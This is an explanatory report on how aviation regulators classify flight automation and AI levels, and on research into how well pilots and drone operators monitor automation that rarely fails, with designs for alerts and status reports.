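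The machine must then detect the failure itself. Suppose ice blocks the drone's airspeed sensor, so the reading stays normal while the real speed falls. The machine compares the false reading with the limits, finds nothing wrong and raises no alert. A pilot who was watching might notice that the power setting and rate of climb did not match the displayed speed. Automation can therefore be very good at a task and still be unfit for Level 4 if it cannot detect when it has gone wrong.

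JARUS allows a crew to leave a function unsupervised only once the machine has been shown to perform the whole function, and only within its "operational design domain", the conditions for which the automation was designed and approved. Functions within a single mode can have different levels of automation. When a drone follows a walking person, for example, finding the person, controlling the flight and reacting to obstacles are separate functions, and the "follow me" mode as a whole may have a different level from any of them.

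The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes weather and geography in operating limits, and points out that the acceptable range of one condition may depend on another. For instance, an aircraft might be able to land itself in a 20-knot crosswind on a dry runway but only in a 10-knot crosswind on a wet one. If the system can't measure how wet the runway is, a person has to find out, so they may still have to watch the weather even when they no longer watch the automation.

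### EASA's AI levels

EASA's own scale deals with artificial intelligence, and the agency's March 2024 guidance applies only to systems that contain machine learning, meaning software that derives its behaviour from data. The scale mainly measures how much authority a system has to make decisions without someone else's approval.

At Level 1A the system adds to what a person perceives or understands, and at Level 1B it helps them choose what to do. At Level 2A ("cooperation") it can act automatically under the person's direction. At Level 2B ("collaboration") it makes some decisions itself and can redivide the tasks with the person during the flight. The person can still intervene in every action at both 2A and 2B. At Level 3A they can override the system only for selected decisions, after an alert, when safety or security requires it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of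 drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At Level 3B no person is involved in the operation.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also lists a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision.

Level 3 had only these outline definitions until June 2026, when EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The agency says Level 3 makes possible operations in which the user is "remotely present, or not present". mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay about the proposal, reports that a person at Level 3A safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, while Level 3B still has nobody involved.

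The essay also describes two kinds of oversight for Level 3. Under "remote oversight", a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. Under "delegated oversight", an independent system emulates a watchful human. This relieves the person, but somebody must then show that the independent system will catch the errors of the system it oversees.

Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* described an earlier version of the sub-levels, in which 3A was "overridable" and 3B "nonoverridable". The distinction depended on whether a person could intervene, whereas the current wording for 3B depends on whether there is a person at all. Someone aboard who cannot override the system would have come under the old 3B but has no obvious place in the current version.

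Some pilots would rather not have a Level 3 yet. The European Cockpit Association, which speaks for them in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers, with full oversight at all times, and cautions against rules that could appear to give AI operational authority. The association is talking about AI at its current level of maturity; applied to all automation, its argument would forbid the unwatched engine controller. It objects partly because nobody has yet shown enough evidence to justify letting pilots stop watching.

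### Where the three schemes agree

All three schemes distinguish automation that a person must watch from automation that they may leave alone. The table compares the schemes by what the person does.

| The person's part | FAA category | JARUS level | EASA level (AI only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performs the task with help | Assistive | 1, often 2 | 1A or 1B |
| Watches the system perform it | Supervised | 3 | 2A or 2B |
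| Responds to alerts | Alternative, if the person can perform the task | 4 | 3A |
| Has no part in it | Autonomous | 5 | 3B |

The rows match only roughly, and the same level number can mean different things on different scales. A drone at JARUS Level 3 needs a person watching continuously, while at EASA Level 3 a person responds to alerts or is absent. A company that advertises "Level 3" without naming the scale hasn't told its operators whether someone must watch continuously.

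JARUS Level 2 can fall into either of two FAA categories, depending on how broadly one defines the task. If the task is to hold the speed the pilot has set, the automation does all of it and the pilot supervises. If the task also includes choosing a safe speed, the automation only assists.

The fleet operator who can end a drone's flight but cannot fly the drone is at EASA's Level 3A and probably JARUS's Level 4. By the FAA's tests, control of the drone's flight path is autonomous, because the operator has no means of controlling it. The FAA would therefore want automation that copes with all possible conditions, whereas JARUS would let the designer restrict the conditions, even at Level 5. The two may differ less in practice, since the FAA also expects limits on where and how an aircraft operates. But the FAA warns that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside those limits, and this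 drone would have to handle them without anyone flying it.

The engine controller cannot go in the last column because a conventional controller contains no AI and so has no EASA level. Yet the FAA would class it as autonomous, and JARUS would place it at Level 5. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* also notes that simple tasks can be highly automated without AI.

The agencies also give conflicting advice on how finely to divide the work. The FAA would split a task such as navigation where necessary. EASA warns applicants against dividing a system into small functions, because nobody was ever going to oversee some of them, and the system would then get too high a level. For example, software that picks out the runway in a camera image may run without anyone checking each image, although the pilot watches the landing as a whole. Rated on its own, the image software looks like Level 3. Both pieces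 of advice make sense, because the FAA is setting requirements for each task and EASA is giving one rating to a whole system.

EASA and the FAA also disagree about vocabulary. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming", while the FAA asks designers to avoid "teaming" and "assistant" because treating a tool as a person can give pilots a false idea of what it can do. EASA partly concedes this by noting that its systems have a "situation representation" rather than situation awareness, though it keeps the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. The FAA's wording is safer for anyone deciding whether to look away, since a pilot might reasonably expect a teammate to mention a problem that the software cannot detect.

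The FAA and EASA may clarify some of this. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the agencies' leaders will track flight deck automation, among other subjects, in regular reviews.

### Unwatched in cruise, watched on approach

Suppose the cargo aircraft can follow its route unwatched for the first 75 minutes, but the operator must monitor the approach and landing. JARUS's scheme can describe this easily because one function can have different levels in different contexts. The FAA's categories also work if cruise and approach navigation count as separate tasks, with cruise classed as "alternative" and approach as "supervised".

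EASA's scale cannot show the change. A system's AI level is fixed by its highest capability, so if this aircraft used machine learning for both phases, it would be at Level 3A from take-off to landing. EASA states that an automation level, unlike an AI level, can change during a flight. A developer can use the fixed AI level to find out which requirements apply, but an operator in the 76th minute cannot use it to decide where to look.

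The transition from unwatched to watched flight is difficult. An operator who has to notice that the approach is about to begin must keep track of the flight throughout the cruise, and is not really free during the 75 unwatched minutes. The system therefore has to call them, early enough for them to find out where the aircraft is and what it is doing before their duty to monitor starts. Other transitions cannot be scheduled: if icing is outside the limits for unwatched flight, the operator may be needed in the 20th minute, and the system must detect the ice in order to call them.

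### "Remain available"

Management by exception requires the operator to be available, but EU Drone Port's summary gives no time limit for responding. Without one, "available" could describe an operator who is planning tomorrow's loads or one who is asleep beside an alarm loud enough to wake them.

A workable definition of availability has to compare the time a person needs to respond with the time the failure allows. The person is available for a failure if they can reliably hear the alert, understand it and give the right command before it is too late for that command to work.

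Suppose the cargo operator needs a minute to end a telephone call, read the alert and order a diversion. They would be available for a fall in oil pressure that leaves ten minutes, but not for the simulated battery-cooling failure, which left about half a minute. Whether a person is available therefore depends partly on how much time the failure leaves. Someone who supervises six aircraft may be available for any one of them but not for two at once.

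If a failure leaves three or four seconds to respond, only someone already watching can act in time. An instruction to "remain available" is then in effect a duty to monitor, and the person's other work is a hazard. Putting more people on call does not help. EASA tells regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and suggests they ask whether the human's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. In a presentation reported by the National Academies, Endsley said that the more reliable automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be able to take over.

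### When the manual says to monitor anyway

A manufacturer might describe an aircraft's route-following as needing no supervision, while the flight manual requires the pilot to monitor the flight path at all times. Lawyers may have added that requirement, or the manufacturer may have copied it from an older manual, but the operator still has to know which document to follow.

The FAA's second test is whether the pilot must monitor the task. The manual requires this, so the automation is supervised, however it is marketed. The operating company cannot expect the pilot to comply with that requirement if it also gives them other work during the flight.

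Deleting the manual's instruction to watch the automation removes a protection that the design relies on if the safety assessment took credit for pilot action, meaning that it counted some failures as less dangerous because a pilot would notice them and respond. If the assessment assumed that nobody was watching, the instruction adds little protection and the manufacturer could withdraw it. An operator can't tell which is true from the manual or from using the aircraft, because the automation behaves identically in both cases until something fails.

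A manual that is too cautious also does harm. If it tells operators to monitor everything, including tasks nobody needs to watch, they will soon learn to ignore the instruction and may ignore it for the one task that depends on them.

### What someone must know before looking away

An operator may stop watching a task when there is evidence that the automation performs it properly throughout its stated operating limits and detects both its own failures and any departure from those limits. The automation must then either handle each failure itself or alert a person early enough for them to respond. EASA asks for validation evidence that covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and a long run of uneventful flights covers mostly normal ones.

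An aircraft that is easy to command may still need a person to watch for failures. Two cargo aircraft could have the same tablet controls, with a box for "deliver by noon", and an operator could learn to use either in an hour. The operator would notice no difference between them on an ordinary day. But if an engine began to fail, one might recognise the problem and choose an airfield, while the other continued along its route until the engine stopped.

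The aircraft in the running example is of the second kind, so its operator may be justified in not watching the route during the cruise, but not in ignoring the oil pressure. The operator should not plan tomorrow's loads during the flight until the operating company either assigns someone else to watch the engine readings or installs a system and shows that it detects the fault.

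## How well people monitor automation that rarely fails

Even if the cargo aircraft's operating company assigned one operator to do nothing but watch the engine readings, that operator might miss a change that came after hundreds of flights with normal readings.

Researchers have studied three mechanisms that could cause an operator to miss a failure. One is a decline in vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare. An operator who would have seen a gauge needle move in the fifth minute may miss it in the fiftieth, despite still trying to watch. A rest might restore the operator's vigilance.

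In this research, complacency means checking automation too seldom because it has been dependable. After 300 uneventful flights, the operator may look at the oil pressure every ten minutes instead of every minute and spend the time on something else. This can happen to a well-rested person, so a break would not help.

People can also lose situation awareness because they no longer act, which researchers call being "out of the loop". A pilot who is managing the engine has to know its state, but one who only watches may see a gauge needle fall without connecting it to the rising oil temperature or the distance to the nearest runway. Looking at the instruments more often would not help the pilot make those connections.

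### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols were missing signals, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task. For two hours, participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and they had to press a key. According to the standard accounts of his 1948 results, people missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

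Thousands of experiments have since found a similar decline. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) reports that most of it usually occurs within 15 minutes.

Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at monitoring over time. One group proposed in 1997 that people become "mindless" and stop putting effort into a dull task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* by measuring the workload and stress people felt during two kinds of vigilance task. They concluded that monitoring is hard work that people cannot sustain. If they are right, telling operators to concentrate harder is poor advice, because concentrating tires them.

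### Automation that is usually right

Unlike Mackworth's participants, who only had to watch, the 40 people in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993) had other tasks as well. In a simple flight simulation on a personal computer, they steered and managed fuel by hand while automation looked for system malfunctions. The automation missed some, which participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions than those with varying reliability.

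An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes a 24-person version of the experiment with 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. The automation handled 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving people to catch the other two or seven. People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while detection stayed low in the constant-reliability group. Within that group, detection did not differ significantly between high and low reliability.

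Some participants in the 1993 experiments had no task except monitoring, and they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and those with other tasks missed them because their attention was elsewhere. In the 1992 version, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so "complacency" is a slightly unfair word for the participants' behavior.

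Even the better automation in these experiments missed one malfunction in eight, too many for use in an airliner. Parasuraman and his colleagues suggested in 1992 that complacency could also be a problem at 99 percent reliability or above. This is plausible because rarer failures give people even less reason to check, but these experiments cannot show how large the effect would be.

### Airline pilots' wandering thoughts

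Casner and Schooler tested whether professionals do better. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator with an experimenter sitting behind them. Each pilot spent three stretches of about 16 minutes as the "pilot monitoring", who watches while a colleague flies and whose duties include calling out assigned altitudes as the aircraft climbs or descends to them. The pilots missed 35 of 142 call-outs, or 25 percent, and only one pilot made all nine of theirs.

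The pilots made 82 percent of the call-outs that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42 percent of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. They seldom watched for more than a few minutes without interruption. Their performance did not decline during a stretch of watching, so fading vigilance does not explain the misses.

In one study, an experimenter asked pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They said they were not 36 percent of the time, and 43 percent of the time when they had no other task. Mind wandering was associated with missed call-outs during arrivals, when one assigned altitude soon followed another. Approaches had longer gaps between altitudes, and pilots' minds wandered mostly during those gaps, so they missed few call-outs. The pilots apparently had some control over when they stopped paying attention.

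Each pilot also flew two arrivals as the "pilot flying". With the highest level of automation, both roles consist mostly of watching, and pilots spent about as much time interacting with the equipment in one as in the other. But they reported thinking about something other than the flight in 21 percent of answers as pilot flying and 41 percent as pilot monitoring. Being responsible for the controls seems to help keep a pilot's mind on the flight, even when the autopilot is flying.

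These results may overstate the danger. A pilot can know the altitude but forget to announce it, and missing a routine call-out is different from missing a failure. The researchers had also told the colleague not to volunteer help, although a real co-pilot normally would.

In an earlier study, published in 2014, the same two researchers questioned 18 airline pilots in a 747 simulator in the same way and found a benefit of automation. With more automation, the pilots thought ahead about the flight more often (56 percent of answers, against 29 percent with less automation). But when everything was going to plan, 21 percent of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7 percent when things were going badly.

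### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

In 1983, before most of these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the monitoring job itself was badly conceived. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, but used aircraft as examples too. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable or inefficient at it.
2. They leave people the tasks they cannot automate, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.
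3. Even a motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.
4. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, the person cannot easily check whether its decisions are right.
5. Skills and knowledge fade without use, and a person who has not been controlling a process needs time to work out its current state.
6. People have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in normal operation.

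She concluded that automation can leave people with a harder job while taking away the practice that would prepare them for it. Ironically, operators of the best systems may need the most expensive training, because automation that hardly ever fails gives them hardly any practice.

The third step is too simple for a cockpit. The pilots in Casner and Schooler's study did not get worse at monitoring over time, although they missed a quarter of their call-outs for other reasons. The fourth step applies strongly to an operator who commands by goal or mission. If the cargo aircraft chooses an unexpected route around a storm, the operator can check the route only by redoing much of the planning.

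The argument also depends on designers leaving the person to deal with failures, which they do not do with a digital engine controller.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

If Bainbridge is right, adding automation should improve normal operation and make failures harder to handle. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested it by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while it functioned, but they performed worse when it failed and had poorer situation awareness.

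The evidence for the benefit was stronger than the evidence for the harm. More automation correlated with better routine performance (0.51) and with worse performance after a failure (0.34), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The loss of situation awareness only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the four kinds of command described earlier, this is roughly the change from flight-path control, where the person chooses each turn, to goal-oriented control, where the system does.

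Most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same pattern among expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out procedures either manually or with a computer system at one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than those with less, and their situation awareness was better on the researchers' measure.

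The two researchers had doubted the theory for some time. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they questioned why designers should use a model that predicted so poorly in complex work. They gave a 2018 talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*. After the plant study, they wrote that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

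Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not tested the model. The model describes what happens when automation fails, but in the study a valve failed while the automation kept working. The measure of situation awareness showed whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a real difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

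The objection about the valve is sound, but it also makes the study more relevant to the cargo aircraft, whose engine would lose oil pressure while the automation worked normally. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that automation need not stop a professional crew from handling a fault in the machinery. However, those crews were attending to the plant, while the cargo operator is planning tomorrow's loads. Studies of drivers who do other tasks are discouraging. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers who did other tasks while the car drove itself had poorer situation awareness than drivers steering by hand.

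The dispute continues. In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a new classification of automation failures, and critics repeated the complaint that the plant study was not a fair test. Another commentator recommended statistical methods that can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, which would make a finding of no difference easier to interpret. Johnson (2025) still described the trade-offs as clear. They are reasonably clear in laboratory tasks, but their size among trained professionals is unknown, so designers can only guess whether the 2014 figures apply to an airliner or a drone control room.

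### Supervising drones

*Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer simulation of a drone service that delivers cookies. Researchers at Penn State simulated a day with five electric vehicles and 60 flights, and gave one vehicle a deteriorating battery. If nobody noticed, that vehicle would eventually take off without enough energy to finish its flight. The simulated team tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the problem perfectly.

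The team members were software models, so they could not get bored or complacent. They failed because the information was in the wrong place or they checked it at the wrong time. When they were busy, they put off monitoring until it was too late. A company could therefore hire very patient people and still miss failures if the person responsible for the battery did not receive its readings. Neogi and colleagues add that delaying other work has immediate consequences, while a skipped check usually goes unnoticed if all is well.

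In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University watch a simulated autonomous car and a simulated autonomous drone. About ten seconds into a trial, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles or drones converged on the car or drone. Participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order.

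Each person did this with only the screens, with only a vest that vibrated to indicate the direction of each hazard, and with both. They did three trials in each of the six combinations. After every trial, they rated their situation awareness and workload. The table gives the averages.

| What participants used | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
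| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Overall, people reported less awareness and more workload with the drone. The vest raised their awareness scores without significantly changing their workload, whether or not the screens were on.

People felt more aware with the screens off partly because of how awareness was scored. The score adds ratings of understanding and available attention, then subtracts a rating of how demanding the situation is. With the drone, lower demand ratings accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement from screens to vest. Demand ratings also help explain the gap between car and drone. With screens only, the two differed more in demand than in the overall awareness score. People found the drone scene harder, as would be expected when hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights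 instead of eight positions on one level.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference between the scenes. They also cite earlier work in which this kind of self-rating was closer to people's confidence than to their knowledge. Their results support trying vibration as an extra way to show where a hazard is. But the results have little bearing on an operator 50 minutes into a quiet flight, because each trial had only ten quiet seconds and a tone announced the hazard.

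### Hands and heads

Bainbridge's fifth step, that skills fade without use, concerns what a person can do after noticing a failure. The 16 pilots who missed a quarter of their call-outs also flew eight further segments to test their manual flying, and Casner, Schooler and two colleagues reported the results separately in 2014. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

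The three licensed pilots in Martos and Duerksen's simulator similarly could not work out a centre of gravity on paper. Pilots may retain steering skills better without practice because they learn them through thousands of repetitions, whereas they can forget the steps of a calculation.

Neither study tested its pilots before they began to rely on automation, so neither can prove that the pilots had lost a skill rather than never had much of it. The 747 pilots were also very experienced, and pilots who have used automation since their first lessons may start with weaker hand-flying skills.

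If the pattern holds, operators of the newer aircraft depend mainly on the skills that seem more fragile. An operator who commands by goal or mission has no stick, so losing hand-flying skills matters little. The remaining work is to judge whether a reading is plausible, choose an airfield and decide whether to continue. An hour of hand-flying a year would not maintain those skills, so operators would need to practise diagnosing faults and planning diversions without the computer's help.

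### Improving the monitor

The evidence on whether training can make people better monitors is not encouraging. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent people from following an automated aid's bad advice. UC Santa Barbara, announcing Casner and Schooler's results, went further and said that people are unlikely to get better at watching computers however carefully employers select or train them. In the paper itself, Casner and Schooler are more hopeful. They suggest that because the pilots could often postpone their daydreams, people might learn to do this better, though they did not test the idea.

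Giving the person a task may also help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when a computer found the target and they controlled weapon release than when everything was automated. But extra work can also distract, as it did when the 747 pilots missed more than half of the call-outs that came due while they were busy. The added task probably has to require the same information as the monitoring. For example, choosing an emergency airfield every ten minutes based on the engine's current state would keep the cargo operator's mind on the flight, whereas filing a report would not.

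Automation can also return a task to the person from time to time. In the other experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one task for ten minutes and then returned it to manual control. People did better on some of the remaining manual tasks while that task was automated, and they had no lasting difficulty when they took it back. Returning a task is harder when the operator cannot do it at all, as with hand-flying over a satellite link.

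A company could instead track the operator's attention. In his thesis *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021), Philippe Rauffet combined physiological and behavioural data to classify people's mental workload while they worked. A similar system might detect that an operator has stopped looking at the engine display. Detecting whether an operator who is looking at the display has understood it would be harder, and people often look without seeing when they are busy with something else. The aircraft also needs a safe response for when the system detects that nobody is paying attention.

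Better displays may help with the loss of understanding. According to slides hosted by NASA, designers can reduce the problems of highly automated systems by making it easier to see what the automation is doing. This would help only operators who still look at the display.

### Relying on monitoring less

The alternative is to rely on an automatic alarm instead of a person to catch failures. Nobody has shown that the 75 percent success rate for call-outs also applies to falling oil pressure, but if it did, a person watching would miss 25 failures in 100, while an alarm that worked 99 percent of the time would miss one. The alarm would also work equally well in the first minute and the ninetieth.

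Neogi and colleagues give three reasons why safety assessors may be unable to assume that a pilot will deal with a failure: the pilot may have too little time, too little situation awareness, or skills that have deteriorated too far. The experiments are reason for designers to worry about situation awareness and skills even when the pilot has plenty of time.

An alarm detects only the problems its designer anticipated. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55 percent of them, and in over 45 percent of those cases the pilots had no checklist or set procedure for the malfunction. Removing the pilots would remove this protection. The figures cover only incidents that ended well, so they don't measure how often pilots fail to save the aircraft, but they show that people sometimes solve problems nobody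 had planned for.

Engineers have known about low oil pressure for a century, and a sensor can measure it and trigger an alarm. For failures like this, which designers can foresee, the case for automatic detection is much stronger than the case for a better-trained watcher. An operating company that hires someone to watch the oil pressure for 90 minutes is using them for the part of the job that people do worst. A person is still worth having for failures that designers can't foresee, but nobody should assume that they are very likely to notice one in time.

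## Staying informed while doing other work

When a low oil pressure alarm sounds, the cargo operator may be halfway through planning the next day's loads. Before choosing a runway, they need to know where the aircraft is, what it is set to do, how much fuel it has and what the weather is around it. A pilot who had been flying would already know most of this, but the operator has to find it out while the engine may be about to stop.

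Someone who may look away from a flight to do other work needs to know, during that work, whether the flight needs their attention now and, if not, when it next will. When they return to the flight, they need information about its current state that they can take in quickly enough to act.

### Displays, check-ins, summaries and alerts

Designers have four main ways to inform such a person, and each costs attention and misses something.

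| Method | Cost in attention | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous display, such as a map beside the operator's other work | A glance whenever the operator thinks of it | Anything that happens between glances |
| Scheduled check-in, such as a prompt every ten minutes | A short interruption each time, usually for nothing | Problems that start and become serious between check-ins |
| Summary on return | Nothing while the operator is away, then perhaps a minute of reading | Anything that needed action during the absence |
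| Alert | Nothing until it sounds, then all of the operator's attention, even if it is false | Anything the system cannot detect |

Periodic checks are a poor way to catch fast failures. Suppose the engine will stop four minutes after the oil pressure starts to fall, and the operator needs one minute to order a diversion, so they have to notice the problem within three minutes. If they check every ten minutes, they have a three in ten chance of checking in time. To be sure of catching the problem, they would have to check every three minutes, or 20 times an hour, and would get little other work done.

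Check-ins are better than alarms for slow changes, such as a headwind that uses up the fuel reserve over an hour. An alarm set at the minimum reserve would sound only after most of the operator's options were gone. A check-in that requires an answer also shows whether the operator is still there.

An alert can catch a fast failure, but it reaches an operator who has been thinking about something else. Combining the alert with a summary makes sense, so that a screen showing an oil-pressure warning, for example, also shows the aircraft's position, the runways within reach and anything the automation has already done.

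### What a status report should contain

Under goal-oriented control, a report full of headings and speeds would leave the operator to work out whether the flight was going well. A more useful report compares the flight with the result they asked for. Halfway through the cargo flight, which left at 10:00, it might look like this:

| Item | Example at 10:45 |
| --- | --- |
| Present goal | Land at the destination by 11:30 |
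| Progress | Halfway; expected to land at 11:34 |
| Margins | Fuel for 50 minutes after landing; crosswind 8 knots below the limit; command link good, but weak from 11:05 to 11:11 |
| Next decision and deadline | Accept the late arrival or choose another airport, by 11:00 |

An operator who knows the deadline knows how long they can safely spend on something else, as far as the system can predict. People may be able to use this information well. The 747 pilots in Casner and Schooler's experiment let their minds wander mostly during the longer gaps between assigned altitudes, when they had little to miss.

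Everything in this example about fuel, weather and the link could be correct while the oil pressure was falling. A report from a single-engine aircraft also needs to include the engine's condition and whether a runway is within gliding distance. It should also show how old it is, because if the link fails, the last report may stay on the screen and an operator who glances at it will see nothing wrong.

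Sprengart (2022), in *An approach to goal directed information management on the flight deck*, designed a cockpit in which information follows from goals. He imagined an airliner with a single pilot, the "mission manager", who sets goals such as being at the gate in Denver at 3 p.m. The aircraft plans and carries out the necessary actions. It flies, navigates, communicates and supervises its own systems, but the mission manager can override it.

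In this scheme, information has to relate to a goal through an action the aircraft has planned. If the goal is to arrive on time, the system might request a climb to 34,000 feet and explain that the tailwind there is 20 knots stronger. The pilot can then judge the request without studying the wind at every altitude. The system also reports progress towards the goal, and Sprengart allows for occasional check-ins meant to keep the pilot involved.

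Sprengart tested his software in a purpose-built simulator, first on separate tasks and then in a flight scenario. He assessed effectiveness, efficiency and user satisfaction, and concluded with 95 percent confidence that the concept's usability was acceptable. Users' comments were also positive. This is encouraging evidence that people can work with such a system, but Sprengart recommends further tests based on performance. Those would need to show whether pilots understand a problem sooner, or make better decisions, than with today's displays.

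The design also relies heavily on the automation. Sprengart assumed that aircraft could already fly fully automatically and set aside the problem of certification. Selecting information by goal works only if the software can identify what threatens the goal. For example, it must be able to infer that falling oil pressure means the engine may stop, which would threaten the goal of being at the gate by 3 p.m.

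### Could anything have reached the crew of Northwest 188?

The 2009 flight that flew past Minneapolis is a good test of these methods because its two pilots looked away for more than an hour, though they had no permission to do so. Plenty of information about the flight was available in the cockpit during that time.

The crew lost radio contact first, after the unfinished change of frequency. The silence would not have seemed strange to them, because a radio is also silent when nobody has anything to say. They could notice the instrument readings and the soundless text messages only by looking at the displays, but they were looking at their laptops.

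The captain was probably out of the cockpit when the controller gave the new frequency, so a summary on his return might have helped. But if the first officer believed he had changed the frequency, he would have reported that all was well. The captain could have discovered the mistake only by asking whether the new controller had answered.

The flight attendant's call finally drew the pilots' attention back to the flight. It interrupted them, somebody had to answer it, and the attendant asked a question about their arrival that they could not answer without checking on the flight.

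A check-in could have done the same much earlier. The crew were out of contact for 77 minutes, so a prompt every 15 minutes would have appeared five times. The prompt would have needed a sound, and preferably a question such as "When did a controller last answer you?", because a pilot can press an "OK" button without looking up from a laptop.

An audible warning that the next decision was overdue would have been more precise. An airliner has to start descending well before it reaches its destination, and this one stayed at cruising altitude. After it passed the last waypoint, the "present goal" line of a status report would have been blank. The system should have had a way to alert the pilots when it ran out of instructions.

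A sound with each text message would probably have alerted them too, but it would also have interrupted crews on every ordinary flight. Playing the sound only after a missed deadline avoids most of those interruptions.

### Work in the cabin or on the mission

A pilot who leaves the controls to help a sick passenger cannot see the cockpit displays. A continuous display helps only if they carry it, and even a tablet is awkward for someone whose hands are full. They need a sound they can hear in the cabin, and the system has to allow time for them to walk back to the controls.

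The deadline in the status report helps the pilot decide whether to go to the cabin. "Nothing expected for 20 minutes" would justify a trip, whereas "approve the approach within two minutes" would not. A warning about a decision that is still ten minutes away can wait until the pilot has finished with the passenger.

Mission duties usually keep the person at the screen but draw their attention away from the flight. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, an advertising article from the drone maker Skydio, describes a police pilot watching an emergency through a drone's camera as its battery runs down. The pilot can call a second drone to take over, and the software flies both aircraft to and from the scene. The pilot then has to keep in mind when the first drone must leave and when the second will arrive. If the second arrives after the first has left, the police will lose sight of the emergency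 until then, so a report that puts the two times side by side is more useful than two separate battery gauges.

The designer can put this report beside the camera image, where the pilot is already looking, but a pilot following a suspect through a crowd may still not read it.

### Flying a fighter while directing drones

Unlike the cargo operator, who can put down tomorrow's load plan at any moment, a fighter pilot who directs several drones cannot stop flying to attend to them. Flying the fighter is itself demanding, possibly under fire, and the two jobs are likely to become difficult at the same time.

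Air & Space Forces Magazine describes plans in which a pilot leading a formation monitors the uncrewed aircraft and directs them only when necessary, but must still consent to any use of weapons. A request for consent may arrive while the pilot is avoiding a missile. The magazine also proposes a scale of autonomy in which a drone at the upper levels may decide the order of its tasks and skip some. Its status reports would then have to include any tasks it has dropped, since a pilot who sees it flying normally may assume it is still doing everything they asked.

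In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) of the German Aerospace Center propose a display to keep pilots informed while they do other work. They worked with fighter pilots to arrange the properties of a mission plan in five levels, from the expected success of the whole mission down to individual parts such as an engine. The display always shows the top three levels, and pilots open the lower two only when they want details.

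In their example, the pilot sees that the mission has an expected success rate of 40 percent and, underneath, that the plan meets 60 percent of its objectives and carries a risk of 80 percent. A row of icons shows the reasons, with grey for normal, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Here, the red icons mark a high risk to the drones and trouble with their tasks. The 40 percent figure alone would be nearly useless, because the pilot would respond differently if the drones might be shot down than if they were running late.

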